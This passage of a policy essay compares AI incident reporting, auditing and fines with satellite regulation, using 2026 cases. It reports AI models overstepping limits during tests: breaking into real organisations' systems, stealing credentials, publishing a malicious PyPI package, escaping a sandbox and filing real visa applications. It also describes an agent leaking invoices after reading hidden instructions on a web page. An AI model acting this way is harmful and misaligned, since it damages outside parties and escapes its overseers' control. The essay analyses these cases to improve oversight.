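| California SB 53 (since January 2026) | Any developer above the computing threshold, to the state's Office of Emergency Services | Death or injury from stolen or altered model weights or from loss of control; catastrophic harm; a model deceiving its developer to evade controls, in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Only the deception trigger |
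| New York RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Large developers, to an office in the state's financial regulator | Largely the same as California | 72 hours | As in California |
| British satellite licences, for comparison | The licensee, to the Civil Aviation Authority | A collision, new debris, or an incident that could lead to failure, loss of control or risk to others | 72 hours | Yes |

The American laws place the duty only on developers. Neither they nor the EU's high-risk duty would cover the leak of the stationer's invoice. (Privacy law might require a report if the invoice contained personal data.)

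In California, an incident report need only include the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short plain description, and whether the incident involved internal use of the model, according to the text of the law in AGORA, an archive of AI legislation (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). The developer does not have to name anyone affected or state how many tasks the model had run.

The law does require some routine reporting. Large developers must send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule of their choosing. These summaries are more like a satellite operator's plan for limiting debris than a count of its failed satellites. From January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must also publish anonymised yearly totals of the incidents it has reviewed.

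The closest equivalent to a collision-avoidance contact is a requirement that each developer publish a way for people to communicate with it. A web form could meet this requirement, and nobody has to answer quickly or be able to stop a model.

### The Anthropic incidents of 2026

Between July and September 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its Claude models broke into the systems of real organisations. All four happened during tests of hacking ability, in which the model had to break into a fictional company's machine and retrieve a hidden piece of text. Anthropic had told the models they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration in a test environment built by an outside partner, Irregular, had left the connection open.

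| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| January | An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 breaks into outside systems |
| April onwards | Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal research model do the same in separate tests |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses that its models broke into Hugging Face |
| 23 July | Anthropic begins to review 141,006 test runs and halts its hacking tests |
| 24 July | It has identified three incidents |
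| 27 July | It notifies Irregular and the three organisations, but manages to reach only two of them |
| 30 July | It publishes an account of the three incidents |
| August | It finds the January incident while gathering records for the evaluator METR |
| 9 September | It discloses the fourth incident and revises its assessment |

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes how three models attacked real systems. Opus 4.7 attacked a company with the same name as the fictional target, stole credentials and gained access to several hundred rows of real data. Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public library of software for the Python programming language. Fifteen real systems ran the package in about an hour, and the model used credentials stolen from one of them to enter a security company's systems. The internal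 model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one, but stopped after identifying the target as real. Neither of the two organisations Anthropic reached had noticed the intrusion.

In July, Anthropic considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a fault in the models, which seemed to believe that they were in a simulation. By September, it had withdrawn that explanation as too strong. It had rerun parts of the Mythos 5 test with clearer signs that the internet was real, and the model carried on unless the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now faulted the models for "biased reasoning", in which a model disregards evidence that it should stop, and for recklessness in pursuing their task. It found no attempt to hide evidence and no goal beyond the assigned task.

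The change of view is a good argument for reporting in two stages. An operator can establish within days whose systems its agent entered and what the agent took, but may need weeks to find out why. If the law requires the first report to state a cause, operators will either report late or guess. A follow-up report should be compulsory, whereas SB 53 only allows a developer to amend its report later.

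The incidents happened during tests in which Anthropic had switched off the safeguards it applies to released models and had instructed the models to break into something. Anthropic thinks the behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use, so the incidents are weak evidence of how often a deployed agent would do such things. But the models entered the systems of organisations that were not taking part in any test.

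| Rule | Would it have required a report on the first three incidents? | Latest date, counting from 24 July |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Almost certainly not, since nobody died or was injured, there was no catastrophe, and Anthropic found no concealment | 8 August, if it had applied |
| New York RAISE Act | No, since it was not in force and has a similar list of triggers | 27 July, if it had applied |
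| EU, high-risk systems | No, since the duty was not yet in force and these were hacking tests | None |
| EU, general-purpose models | Unclear | 8 August, under the code's 15-day limit |
| British occurrence rule, if extended to AI | Yes | 27 July |

The answer for California is fairly certain because the state has already ruled out a similar case. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reported that an official from the Office of Emergency Services told a hearing in August that OpenAI's intrusion into Hugging Face "did not meet the threshold". KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* attributed this partly to an express exclusion for safety evaluations, but that exclusion covers only the deception trigger, and only evaluations designed to provoke deception. The intrusion fell short mainly because it caused no deaths, injuries or catastrophic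 damage.

Whether EU law required Anthropic to report the incident depends partly on what was in the stolen data. If it included personal details of people in Europe, Anthropic may have had to report a breach of rights that EU law protects. It is also debatable whether the duty covers a model still under test. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* notes that OpenAI notified EU authorities about Hugging Face, but it may have done so voluntarily.

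None of these rules would have produced a report in January or April, because a company can't report an intrusion it hasn't noticed. Even Britain's 72-hour deadline starts only when the licensee becomes aware of the problem. The January incident went unnoticed for about seven months, so earlier monitoring would have helped far more than a shorter deadline. A deadline that starts at discovery also gives a careless company a reason not to look. The supervisor should therefore require operators to review their logs on a schedule, and ask them to state in every report how long the problem went unnoticed.

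Several governments and companies now want wider reporting. OpenAI has asked for a stronger SB 53, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. On 18 November, the Governor of California announced recommendations that include expanded incident reporting, in *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). The White House's AI task force said in October that developers must disclose incidents immediately, according to Hoefer's *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (2026). The task force put a senior defence official in charge of designing the process.

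The demand followed a further disclosure by Anthropic. A model that was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a US visa form couldn't load it, so it found and used the real State Department site. It filed 20 incomplete applications between May and August. The department processed none of them and said its systems had not been compromised, so a rule that required reports only of serious harm would not have covered the episode.

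Developers can reasonably object to reporting everything that happens in tests. Safety tests are meant to provoke bad behaviour, and a company that had to report each example might run fewer or easier tests. The duty to report should therefore depend on where the effects occur. If a model misbehaves inside a sealed environment, the developer need only record it. If the model acts on an outside system without permission, the developer should report it within 72 hours, even if it happened during a test and nobody lost money.

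### A report form for agents

An operator's urgent notice should fit on one page. The example below uses the leaked invoice, with invented dates.

| Field | What the purchasing firm would write |
|---|---|
| Operator and contact | Registration number or host's reference; office manager's phone number; host's emergency line |
| Time of event and of discovery | 3 March, 10:42; discovered 10 March, when the stationer called |
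| What happened | The agent emailed four suppliers' invoices to an unknown address |
| Setting | Live use (the other choices are test and training) |
| People affected, and whether they know | The stationer knows; the firm told the other three suppliers on 10 March; two of the stationer's customers paid fake bills |
| Worst likely result if nobody had noticed | More fake bills, using all four suppliers' details |
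| Versions and permissions | Model and software versions; access to email and the accounts system |
| What stopped it | The manager paused the agent on 10 March |
| Suspected cause | Hidden text on a seller's page; not confirmed |
| Might others be affected? | Yes, any purchasing agent that reads the same page; address attached |
| Evidence kept | Full action log from 1 March |

The firm would send this by 13 March and a fuller account within, say, 60 days. The question about other operators is the most urgent for the supervisor, which could warn hosts about the page the same day.

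The contact has to be someone who can pause the agent. A small firm can't staff a phone at night, but its host probably can, so the form should list the host's emergency line as a backup. Satellite operators get 10 days to update their contact details, but an agent can do a lot of damage in that time, so its operator should update the number before a change takes effect. A victim also has to know which operator to call. KQED reports that Hugging Face detected and stopped the attack on its own, days before OpenAI traced the attack to its tests. Agents' messages and requests therefore need to carry a reference to the operator, as the register would require.

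The half-yearly return would be mostly numbers, which the agent's software could fill in.

| Figure for six months | Purchasing agent |
|---|---|
| Tasks run (one stock check each working day, with any orders that follow) | 125 |
| Tool calls and other actions | 50,000 |
| Requests for human approval | 18 |
| Actions that the software blocked | 7 |
| Actions that the monitor flagged, and share reviewed | 52, all reviewed |
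| Near misses | 2 |
| Incidents that affected someone outside | 1 |
| Longest time from event to discovery | 7 days |

The supervisor needs the number of tasks to compare incident rates. If one company reports 12 incidents in 60,000 tasks and another reports 40 in 800,000, the second has more incidents but a lower rate, at 0.5 per 10,000 tasks instead of 2. The FCC can work out a failure rate for satellites because it knows roughly how many each company operates, but usually only the operator or its host knows how many tasks an agent has run.

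It is easy to manipulate a denominator or choose a bad one. Anthropic's first review found six runs with intrusions among 141,006, or about one in 23,500. Its later search covered roughly 481 million records of many kinds and found seven such runs, or about one in 69 million. The second rate is nearly 3,000 times lower, mostly because many of the added records came from work with little chance of producing an intrusion. The return should also state how many tasks gave the agent the access it needed to cause the kind of harm being counted. For leaked invoices, for example, it could count the tasks in which the agent had access to email. Requiring the number of actions as well makes it harder to lower the reported rate by splitting one task into ten.

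Incident rates based on few tasks are unreliable. One incident in 125 tasks is a rate of 80 per 10,000, which looks terrible but could be bad luck. A firm with no incidents in 125 tasks could still have a true rate as high as about 2.4%, or one in 42, because the 95% upper confidence limit after *n* tasks without an incident is roughly 3 divided by *n*. The supervisor should pool the figures of small firms that use the same host or model before drawing conclusions.

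### Getting enough reports, but not too many

Operators have reason to keep quiet about incidents, since a report can lead to lawsuits, bad publicity and an inspection. GovAI observes that the public learned of the recent AI incidents through independent research and disclosures by AI companies, victims and government evaluators, although several jurisdictions already had reporting rules. Nobody knows how many incidents remain undisclosed.

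Publishing incident rates could make this worse. A firm that installs a better monitor will find more problems and appear more dangerous than a competitor that isn't looking. The return therefore includes how much the firm reviewed and how long problems went unnoticed. A supervisor should be more suspicious of a large operator that reports nothing than of one that reports several near misses and fixes them. It should also avoid ranking firms by reported incidents until it can check the figures.

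Some incidents will never appear in a developer's report because the developer cannot see them. Matias and Zhang (2026), in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, call for independent reporting on agents and openly available models. They cite a demonstration by University of Toronto researchers in which openly available models running on local machines powered a computer worm that changed its strategy as it spread. The developer of a downloaded model would receive no record of such an attack, so victims and researchers need a way to file reports themselves. California already accepts reports from the public, but only about incidents that meet its high threshold. A supervisor of agents should accept a report from the stationer, who might otherwise have to wait for the purchasing firm to admit its mistake.

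Too many reports can be as unhelpful as too few. If 100,000 operators each reported two near misses a month, the supervisor would receive 2.4 million reports a year. Reading them at 10 minutes each would take 400,000 hours, a year's work for about 240 full-time officials, and the important ones would be easy to miss. A strict penalty for failing to report would increase the number further, because cautious lawyers would advise operators to report everything.

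A narrower definition of a near miss would help. When the card company refuses an order above the agent's limit, the control has worked, and the firm only needs to count the refusal in the half-yearly return. If the agent sends the stationer's invoice to a fraudster and the email bounces because of a misspelt address, only luck has prevented harm. The firm should report that within 72 hours, because the same instruction may succeed against somebody else. It can simply count other near misses in the return, unless the fault probably affects other operators.

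Near-miss reports are useful because serious accidents are rare, and a supervisor that waits for enough accidents to learn from will allow a lot of harm it could have prevented. The figures will be rough in the first few years, since firms will disagree about what could have happened.

### Protecting the people and firms that report

British occurrence reports exist only to prevent accidents, not to assign blame, and the rules require anonymity for the people who prepare them. But the regulator can order a licensed company to stop its activities after reading a report, and can take enforcement action if the company reports late. A company that reports a problem may therefore still lose business.

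Full immunity would encourage more honest reporting, but it would also let a careless firm escape a penalty by reporting the incident. It would be particularly unfair if the purchasing firm's report prevented the stationer from claiming for its losses. A reasonable compromise is to reduce or waive the penalty for an honest mistake that the firm reports on time, while leaving victims free to sue and to obtain the action log as evidence. The firm should not get this protection if it acted deliberately or hid what it knew. Some firms would still stay silent on their lawyers' advice, because a lawsuit can cost more than any penalty.

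The supervisor must also choose how much of a report to keep confidential. California exempts incident reports from its public records law, and officials must consider trade secrets and security before passing them on. Secrecy makes companies more willing to describe a weakness that others could exploit. But it keeps the information from people who could use it to protect themselves, and a yearly summary of anonymised totals arrives too late to help them. The supervisor could keep the full report confidential and publish a short warning within days, without naming the company. The operator should also have to tell those affected directly, which SB 53's reporting rules do not require.

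Employees often know about a problem before the company admits it. SB 53 protects those who report serious dangers, but only if their job involves assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, criticises late amendments that narrowed who qualifies. Companies can argue that wider protection would encourage people who misunderstand what they have seen to leak trade secrets. That risk is manageable if the protection covers only reports to the supervisor, which must keep them confidential. The protection should also cover contractors. The misconfiguration behind the Anthropic incidents was in an outside company's test environment, and an engineer there who spotted it would not have been Anthropic's employee.

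## Checking what operators report and penalising breaches

The purchasing firm reported in its half-yearly return that someone had reviewed all 52 actions its monitor flagged. A supervisor can accept the figure or ask to see the reviews. The FCC faced a similar choice when it rewrote its satellite rules in July 2026. It decided to accept operators' signed statements and to punish any operator that turns out to have broken the rules.

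### The FCC's choice to enforce afterwards

The FCC argues that it can rely on certifications only if it deals quickly with anyone whose conduct contradicts what they certified. It adds that fines and revocation are not enough in space, because an operator may be unable to correct a breach once its satellite is in orbit.

Two commenters, Howard and Stilwell, suggested that the FCC verify certifications after granting a licence, either periodically or at random. The FCC rejected periodic reviews as an unnecessary burden on licensees and its own staff, and did not discuss random checks separately.

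Instead, the FCC will rely partly on automatic termination, in which a licence ends in listed cases without a decision by officials. For example, a foreign-licensed satellite loses its access to the American market if it stops operating in orbit or if its home licence lapses. An operator whose licence ends this way must keep control of the satellite until it has left orbit, and may ask the FCC to reinstate the licence. The FCC will also rely on applicants' records, since a company with a history of anomalies or breaches loses the presumption of approval.

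The satellite industry's trade association wanted the rules to separate honest mistakes from wilful or repeated violations. The FCC agreed that intent matters but refused to set fixed tiers, preferring to judge each case individually.

Both substitutes for checking are weak against breaches that nobody discovers. Automatic termination works well for facts that are easy to establish, such as whether a foreign licence is still valid, but the FCC can't act on a false certification until somebody discovers it. Likewise, an applicant that has broken the rules without being caught still has a clean record. An operator of AI agents could also escape a bad record by closing one company and opening another, so the record should follow the owners and managers.

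Random checks would probably be less of a burden than the FCC fears. Suppose it checked 5% of 1,000 licensees each year, and a check found an existing breach 80% of the time. The FCC would then have a 4% chance of finding a lasting breach in any one year, and about a 56% chance (1 − 0.96²⁰) over a 20-year licence. If each check took 40 hours, the 50 checks a year would occupy slightly more than one full-time official. These figures are invented, but the burden would have to be many times greater to justify making no checks.

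### Site inspections in Britain

Britain's regulator, the Civil Aviation Authority, says inspections and site visits are central to its monitoring. A senior inspector, who carries a warrant card or similar authorisation, may examine equipment, take photographs and samples, ask for documents and remove materials for further study. Specialists without a warrant can come along to help. The licensee must let them in and may have to take equipment apart for them.

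Inspectors normally announce their visits, some of which are virtual, and send an agenda. If they think a situation may be dangerous, or that delay could harm public safety or national security, they can demand entry at any time. The regulator visits complex, novel or risky operations more often, and returns sooner if it has doubts about a company.

A company may withhold only material covered by legal privilege or by a claim to confidentiality of communications, so it can't withhold a document just because it is commercially sensitive.

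An inspector who finds a breach, or expects one, can issue a contravention notice, which identifies the problem and sets a deadline for fixing it. If the company misses the deadline, a warning notice follows, and then a prohibition notice that bans the activity. The inspector can go straight to a prohibition when there is a significant risk to safety or national security, and the company can appeal. Under the *Space Industry Act 2018*, failing to comply with a licence condition is also a criminal offence.

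The early steps suit AI agents because most breaches by small firms will be minor, such as a gap in the log or an outdated contact. A notice with a two-week deadline would get many of these fixed without a fine. Few inspections would require a visit. The inspector could pick 20 working days at random from the past six months and give the firm one day to produce the logs for those dates. If the firm had lost or altered its logs for a tenth of all days, the sample would have about an 88% chance (1 − 0.9²⁰) of including at least one of them.

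The firm might rewrite a log before handing it over. To prevent this, its software could calculate a fingerprint of the log, a short string of characters that changes if anyone alters the file, and send it to the host each night. The inspector would recalculate the fingerprint and compare it with the host's copy. This would not expose actions that the software never recorded, so the inspector should also compare the log with the card company's list of payments.

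### How American regulators learned of breaches

The best-known American case concerns Swarm Technologies, a start-up that wanted to run a network of tiny satellites. Its first four were each a quarter the size of a standard small "cubesat", and the FCC thought them too small to track reliably. IEEE Spectrum's *Swarm Wants You to Know Where Its Rogue Satellites Are* reports that Swarm had added GPS units and radar reflectors to make them easier to track, but the FCC still turned down the application. A month later, in January 2018, Swarm launched the satellites anyway on an Indian rocket.

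According to the FCC's *In the Matter of Swarm Technologies, Inc* (2018), the company admitted the launch only after the FCC had discovered it. The investigation also found unauthorised radio tests with weather balloons and other equipment. Swarm agreed to pay $900,000 and follow a five-year compliance plan.

Besides fining Swarm, the FCC suspended a permission it had already given the company for four more satellites. An official explained in *STA 0026-EX-ST-2018 Grant Set Aside* (Serafini 2018) that the agency wanted to assess whether the earlier launch, and Swarm's statements about it, affected the company's fitness to hold a licence. The suspension came in March 2018, and the four satellites missed their planned launch in April. But the FCC approved three others in September, while the investigation was still open, and they were in orbit before the settlement.

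*FCC Fines Swarm $900,000 for Unauthorized Smallsat Launch* (Henry 2018) quotes Michael O'Rielly, then an FCC commissioner, who thought the penalty "probably not significant enough to deter future behavior" but expected the bad press to do so. The article also reports that Spaceflight, the company that had arranged the launch, said it would start checking that customers had the necessary licences instead of relying on them to regulate themselves. That change may have mattered more, and a company that hosts AI agents could likewise refuse to run an agent for an operator that should have registered and hasn't.

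In 2016, the company now called L3Harris sought an experimental licence for HSAT-1, a satellite the size of a briefcase. The FCC's *Satellite Licensing and Enforcement Involving Non-Governmental Entities* records 324 transmissions to the satellite outside the authorised frequencies over 13 days. The satellite's own transmissions to the ground were within the licence, and nobody suffered harmful interference. The company paid $100,000 in 2019 and adopted a compliance plan.

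In two later cases, the companies themselves were the first to report the problem. In one, Intelsat told the FCC in March 2023 that its Galaxy 35 satellite had reached its authorised position, when it was 0.2 degrees away, about 150 kilometres at that height. Advanced Television's *Intelsat fined for “unauthorised satellite operation”* (2024) reports that Intelsat disclosed the mistake a month later and paid $160,000.

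As a condition of its licences, the satellite communications provider Marlink agreed in 2022 to notify the Justice Department before giving foreign employees access to certain American records and infrastructure. The FCC's *In the Matter of Marlink, Inc* (2026) found that the company had failed to submit 186 employees for timely vetting. The inquiry began after Marlink sent the department a notice about some employees in May 2024. Marlink paid $175,000 in January 2026, in what the FCC called the first enforcement of an agreement of this kind.

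Encouragingly, companies reported information that led to penalties. But Intelsat corrected its own error within a month and still paid more than L3Harris did for 324 unauthorised transmissions. Intelsat's error was serious because it had given the FCC false information, but another operator might still conclude that staying silent costs less. Silence would be even safer for the operator of an AI agent, because outsiders can't track the agent. A supervisor of agents should therefore offer a large penalty reduction for prompt disclosure and announce it in advance.

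### When a fine is large enough

A fine deters a deliberate breach when

*p* × *F* > *G*,

where *p* is the chance that the supervisor detects and penalises the breach, *F* is the fine and *G* is what the operator gains by the breach. Take a fine of $150,000, the amount that the satellite company DISH paid in an FCC settlement in 2023 over its EchoStar-7 satellite. If an operator has a 10% chance of being caught, the expected fine is $15,000. A company that cares only about money would commit any breach that saved it more than that.

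The formula leaves out other losses. If being caught also costs the company *L* in delays, lost customers or lawsuits, the test becomes *p* × (*F* + *L*) > *G*. For a start-up such as Swarm, which depended on future licences, *L* may have been larger than the fine. For a firm that uses an AI agent to buy its own office supplies, *L* may be small, because the firm has no licence to lose and its customers may never hear of the breach.

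Many breaches are also careless rather than deliberate. Marlink's came from an inadequate screening procedure. In such cases, the fine has to be large enough to make better procedures worth paying for. Suppose a procedure costs $50,000 and cuts the chance of a breach from 10% to 2%. Even if every breach were detected and fined $150,000, the procedure would save the company only $12,000 in expected fines (8% of $150,000), so the company would save money by going without it.

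The purchasing firm's monitor flags about 104 actions a year. Reviewing them at five minutes each and $45 an hour costs about $390. The large company with 5,000 agents needs 21 reviewers, who would cost about $1.7 million a year at $80,000 each.

| Operator | Saved by skipping reviews for a year | Fine needed if the chance of detection is 10% | Fine needed if it is 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purchasing firm | $390 | $3,900 | $780 |
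| Company with 5,000 agents | $1.7 million | $17 million | $3.4 million |

A single fixed fine can't suit both operators, because one high enough to deter the large company would ruin the small one. The table also shows why raising the chance of detection helps. At a 50% chance, a fine of double the gain is enough, but at 10% it has to be ten times the gain, which a court may find excessive or the firm may be unable to pay.

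Fines under American AI laws look small by this test. New York's RAISE Act allows up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers. California's SB 53 also caps fines at $1 million per violation. A $1 million fine is 0.2% of a year's revenue for a developer at the RAISE Act's $500 million revenue threshold, and 0.01% for one with $10 billion in revenue. With a 10% chance of detection, the expected fine is at most $100,000, less than it would cost to employ one good safety engineer.

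The EU's AI Act scales its maximum fines with company size. For most breaches by companies, the maximum is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, though small firms face the lower of the two. For a company with a turnover of $500 million, 3% is $15 million, fifteen times New York's fine for a first breach.

Supporters of the American laws can answer that a developer that broke them would face bad publicity, private lawsuits and perhaps stricter legislation, all of which belong in *L*. This is a fair point about a famous company that hides a disaster, but it is weaker for routine duties, such as keeping an incident report accurate, because a breach might never make the news. For these duties, a percentage of revenue is the better ceiling on fines, and the supervisor should set each fine according to the gain and the harm from the breach. The law governing the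 FCC's fines already lists sensible factors, including the gravity of the violation and the company's culpability, past offences and ability to pay.

### Outside evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI

Fines can work only if someone detects breaches. Private organisations invited by the leading AI companies have done most of the outside checking of those companies so far. For years these organisations mainly tested new models before release. OpenAI's *Strengthening safety with external testing* dates the company's programme of such tests to the launch of GPT-4.

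Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing a finished model misses too much. The break-in at Hugging Face happened during an internal test, long before an outsider checking the final version could have noticed it. Some risks also depend on how the company uses a model and whether its monitors cover every use, and a model may behave better when it recognises a test. Apollo has a stake in this argument because it wants to be an embedded evaluator, but the Anthropic and OpenAI incidents of 2026 support it.

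In October 2026, Anthropic began giving staff of the nonprofit METR access similar to that of its own employees. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company can't publish everything relevant to safety because some of it would help malicious actors or competitors, so it lets evaluators see the information and report their conclusions. Six METR staff have company equipment, workspace and internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic likens them to the examiners that regulators place inside banks. It also works with SecureBio and Accenture, which have less access and narrower rights to publish.

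OpenAI followed in November. In *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026), it names four assessors, each with an agreed scope: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire.

| Arrangement | Access | What the company can withhold or cut | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's review of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report | The internal report only | Any part of the review | Anthropic could veto it |
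| METR inside Anthropic, from October 2026 | Employee-like, for six people | Non-public information, though METR can disclose that cuts were made | Anthropic has no veto |
| OpenAI's four assessors, from November 2026 | An agreed scope for each | Confidential information | Assessors publish independently; OpenAI can ask for a delay |
| British space inspector | Any relevant site, equipment or document, by law | Privileged or confidential communications | The regulator keeps most of what it learns confidential |

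A developer's power to make cuts has already limited the evidence published in one independent assessment. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it made the cuts to protect information that could help other developers.

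That reason is plausible here, because competitors would want methods that speed up research. METR also listed, as far as it could, the important evidence it had been unable to discuss. But readers still have to trust METR's judgement on the points that matter most. If Anthropic cut as much from an incident report, the public would learn little about what went wrong.

Anthropic could have vetoed the whole of METR's earlier *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), but it cut nothing. The reviewers had seen only Anthropic's own report, so they had few secrets to reveal. The absence of cuts is therefore a poor measure of an evaluator's independence. In a later pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, METR had access to each company's most capable internal models. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to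 March 2026)* (2026) states that, except where it notes otherwise, the companies removed nothing important to its conclusions.

Money can also influence an evaluator. Anthropic's criteria bar evaluators from holding its shares or depending on it financially or operationally. METR raises donations, while Accenture is a commercial consultancy with an interest in keeping its clients. But independence requires more than separate finances. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, quotes METR acknowledging that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a building with some of them. Gyges argues that an accountant with comparable ties would have to step aside, that METR has too few staff, and that Anthropic can withdraw its authority at any time.

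Gyges wrote a month before Anthropic announced its terms, and the lack of a veto in them answers part of the criticism. The last objection still holds, because METR can publish an unfavourable report but can't order Anthropic to do anything or insist on staying. The social ties are harder to avoid than Gyges allows, since few people understand these systems well enough to examine them, and many of those people know each other. Publishing the ties, as METR does, is better than hiding them. Rotating the people assigned to each company would also help.

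From 2028, Illinois will require yearly audits, adding a check that developers can't cancel. An annual audit is too slow to stop a misbehaving agent, but it can establish whether the developer's monitors ran all year and whether anyone dealt with their alarms. Its value will depend on who chooses the auditor. If the developer chooses, as companies usually do for financial audits, an auditor that reports too many problems may lose next year's contract. The state could avoid this by assigning auditors from an approved list and charging developers a fee to pay for them.

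### Can employees speak to evaluators?

Evaluators who work inside a company still depend on its employees to tell them which records matter. A dispute at OpenAI in October 2026 raised doubts about how freely employees can do so. The Associated Press, in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), reported that the company had dismissed Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni for what it called a "breach of trust". OpenAI said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

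The three researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was the manner of communicating with METR, and replied that talking to METR was part of the job. In a letter, the three said they feared the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

The public evidence doesn't settle who is right. A company may reasonably dismiss someone who mishandles secrets, even if that person works on safety, and giving an evaluator access does not entitle every employee to send it whatever they like. But if Korbak's account is accurate, the dispute was about how an employee spoke to an organisation that the company wanted outsiders to trust. A month later, OpenAI named METR as one of its assessors. Whoever is right, the dismissed employees' colleagues may now ask a lawyer before answering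 an evaluator's question, or say nothing.

California's whistleblower law would not clearly protect employees who give information to a private evaluator such as METR. It covers only some employees, and protects them only when they report to the state's attorney general, a federal authority or suitable people inside the company. Contracts could fill some of the gap by stating that employees may answer any question within the evaluator's scope, and by naming someone who can rule on doubtful cases the same day. The company could record what employees hand over without requiring prior approval. A right enforceable in court would give an employee who fears dismissal more protection than a clause in a contract between two organisations.

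### What a public inspector could add

A public inspector with powers like the British ones could enter a company without an invitation. The companies that invite METR in are probably not the ones that most need watching, and no private evaluator can demand logs from a firm that runs a downloaded model. The inspector could also obtain records from hosts, card companies and suppliers, compare them with the operator's reports, and see the evidence a developer had cut from a published assessment. Employees would have a legal duty to answer the inspector's questions, which would give them a defence if their employer objected. The inspector could order the company to fix a fault.

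With public authority, an inspector could also test agents without relying on the operator's records. If a supplier agreed, the inspector could hide a harmless instruction on a product page, telling purchasing agents to add a particular word to the delivery note. An order with that word would show that the agent had obeyed text it should only have read. The inspector could then trace the order to its operator and ask for the log. Some models may detect such a test, so the page would have to look ordinary. The law should limit these tests to instructions that cost the firm nothing.

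There are serious arguments against a public inspector. AI companies pay far more than governments, so the state may struggle to hire people who can tell a real safeguard from a convincing presentation. Each extra person with access to a developer's models and secrets is also someone a spy could bribe or deceive. A government might also abuse its power, which METR doesn't have, by using inspections to punish a company that criticised it or to get early access to a powerful model.

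The comparison with banking is also less reassuring than Anthropic suggests. The Federal Reserve's own review of the collapse of Silicon Valley Bank in 2023 found that its supervisors had identified weaknesses but failed to make the bank fix them quickly enough. Legal powers achieve little if officials are slow to use them. A company could also cite a clean inspection as proof of safety when the inspectors had missed the problem.

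Inspection could also leave the public less informed. British inspectors see more than most private evaluators, but their regulator discloses little of what they find. METR publishes its conclusions even when it can't publish the evidence. An inspectorate for AI should therefore have to publish a short account of each inspection of a large developer, and state what it left out and why.

The British practice of sending specialists with a warranted inspector would reduce the hiring problem. A supervisor could employ a few officials with legal powers and bring in people from METR, Apollo or a university for the technical work. The specialists would have the inspector's right of access while they helped, and the company under inspection could not dismiss them. Private evaluations could continue, since a developer may share more with people it has chosen. For purchasing agents, random requests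 for logs and occasional test pages would be enough, and most small firms would go years without hearing from an inspector.

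## Keeping supervision in force through updates, sales and insolvency

A permission describes a satellite or an agent as it was on one date, under an owner who could pay for its upkeep. An agent may later stop matching its entry in the register, even if the entry was accurate when it was made. If the developer replaces the model, or the operator sells its business or goes bankrupt, the conditions on file may bind someone who can no longer carry them out, or nobody at all.

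### A satellite that changed hands in orbit

In late 2025, HEO, an Australian company that photographs other spacecraft, bought a working satellite from its manufacturer, Satellogic, and renamed it Continuum-1. The satellite had been launched years earlier from Cape Canaveral on an American rocket, without Australia's involvement. HEO (2026) announced the purchase in January, saying that it had full operational control and that Satellogic would continue to help run the satellite.

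Australian law has no permission that fits such a purchase. The Australian Space Agency's *Decisions about space activities* lists five kinds of permission, which cover launches, launch sites, returns to Earth, payloads launched overseas and high-power rockets. The Space Review's *Ownership without oversight* explains that the agency therefore can't attach conditions to HEO's operation of the satellite, demand reports on its manoeuvres or step in if something looks dangerous. It also can't ask to see a disposal plan, which it may want soon because the satellite is near the end of its design life. In Payload's *HEO Buys Satellogic’s In-Orbit Sat*, HEO's chief executive, Will Crowe, said it had about a year left, or perhaps three at most.

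Satellogic had built the satellite to photograph the ground, but HEO then used it to approach a discarded Chinese rocket stage and stay nearby. The Space Review dates these manoeuvres to February 2026, but HEO (2026) was still describing the mission as a plan on 23 February, so the close approach may have come later. HEO has since released a picture taken from about 40 kilometres away and says the satellite can now watch an object for days instead of photographing it in passing.

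Nothing suggests that HEO was careless, but flying near an object that can't steer or answer a radio call carries a different risk from photographing farmland, and the regulator had no say in the change. The Australian government helped pay for the mission through a defence research programme, so one part of the state was funding an activity that another part had no power to supervise.

The government has begun to look at activities of this kind. In a letter titled *Statement of expectations for the Australian Space Agency*, the responsible assistant minister asks the agency to develop options for regulating "on-orbit operations", among other new activities (Charlton, 2026). The letter does not mention HEO or commit the government to a bill.

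### Recognition, bonds and seller liability

The Space Review proposes that Australian companies should need authorisation to buy, sell or hand over control of a satellite in orbit. To enforce this, Australia would accept supervision by a foreign operator's home regulator if that regulator is as good as its own, and would receive regular updates. Otherwise, the operator would lodge a performance bond, a sum that Australia holds for the life of the satellite and keeps if the operator breaks its conditions or causes damage that Australia has to pay for. In both cases, the Australian seller would be held responsible for giving false information or breaking the transfer rules.

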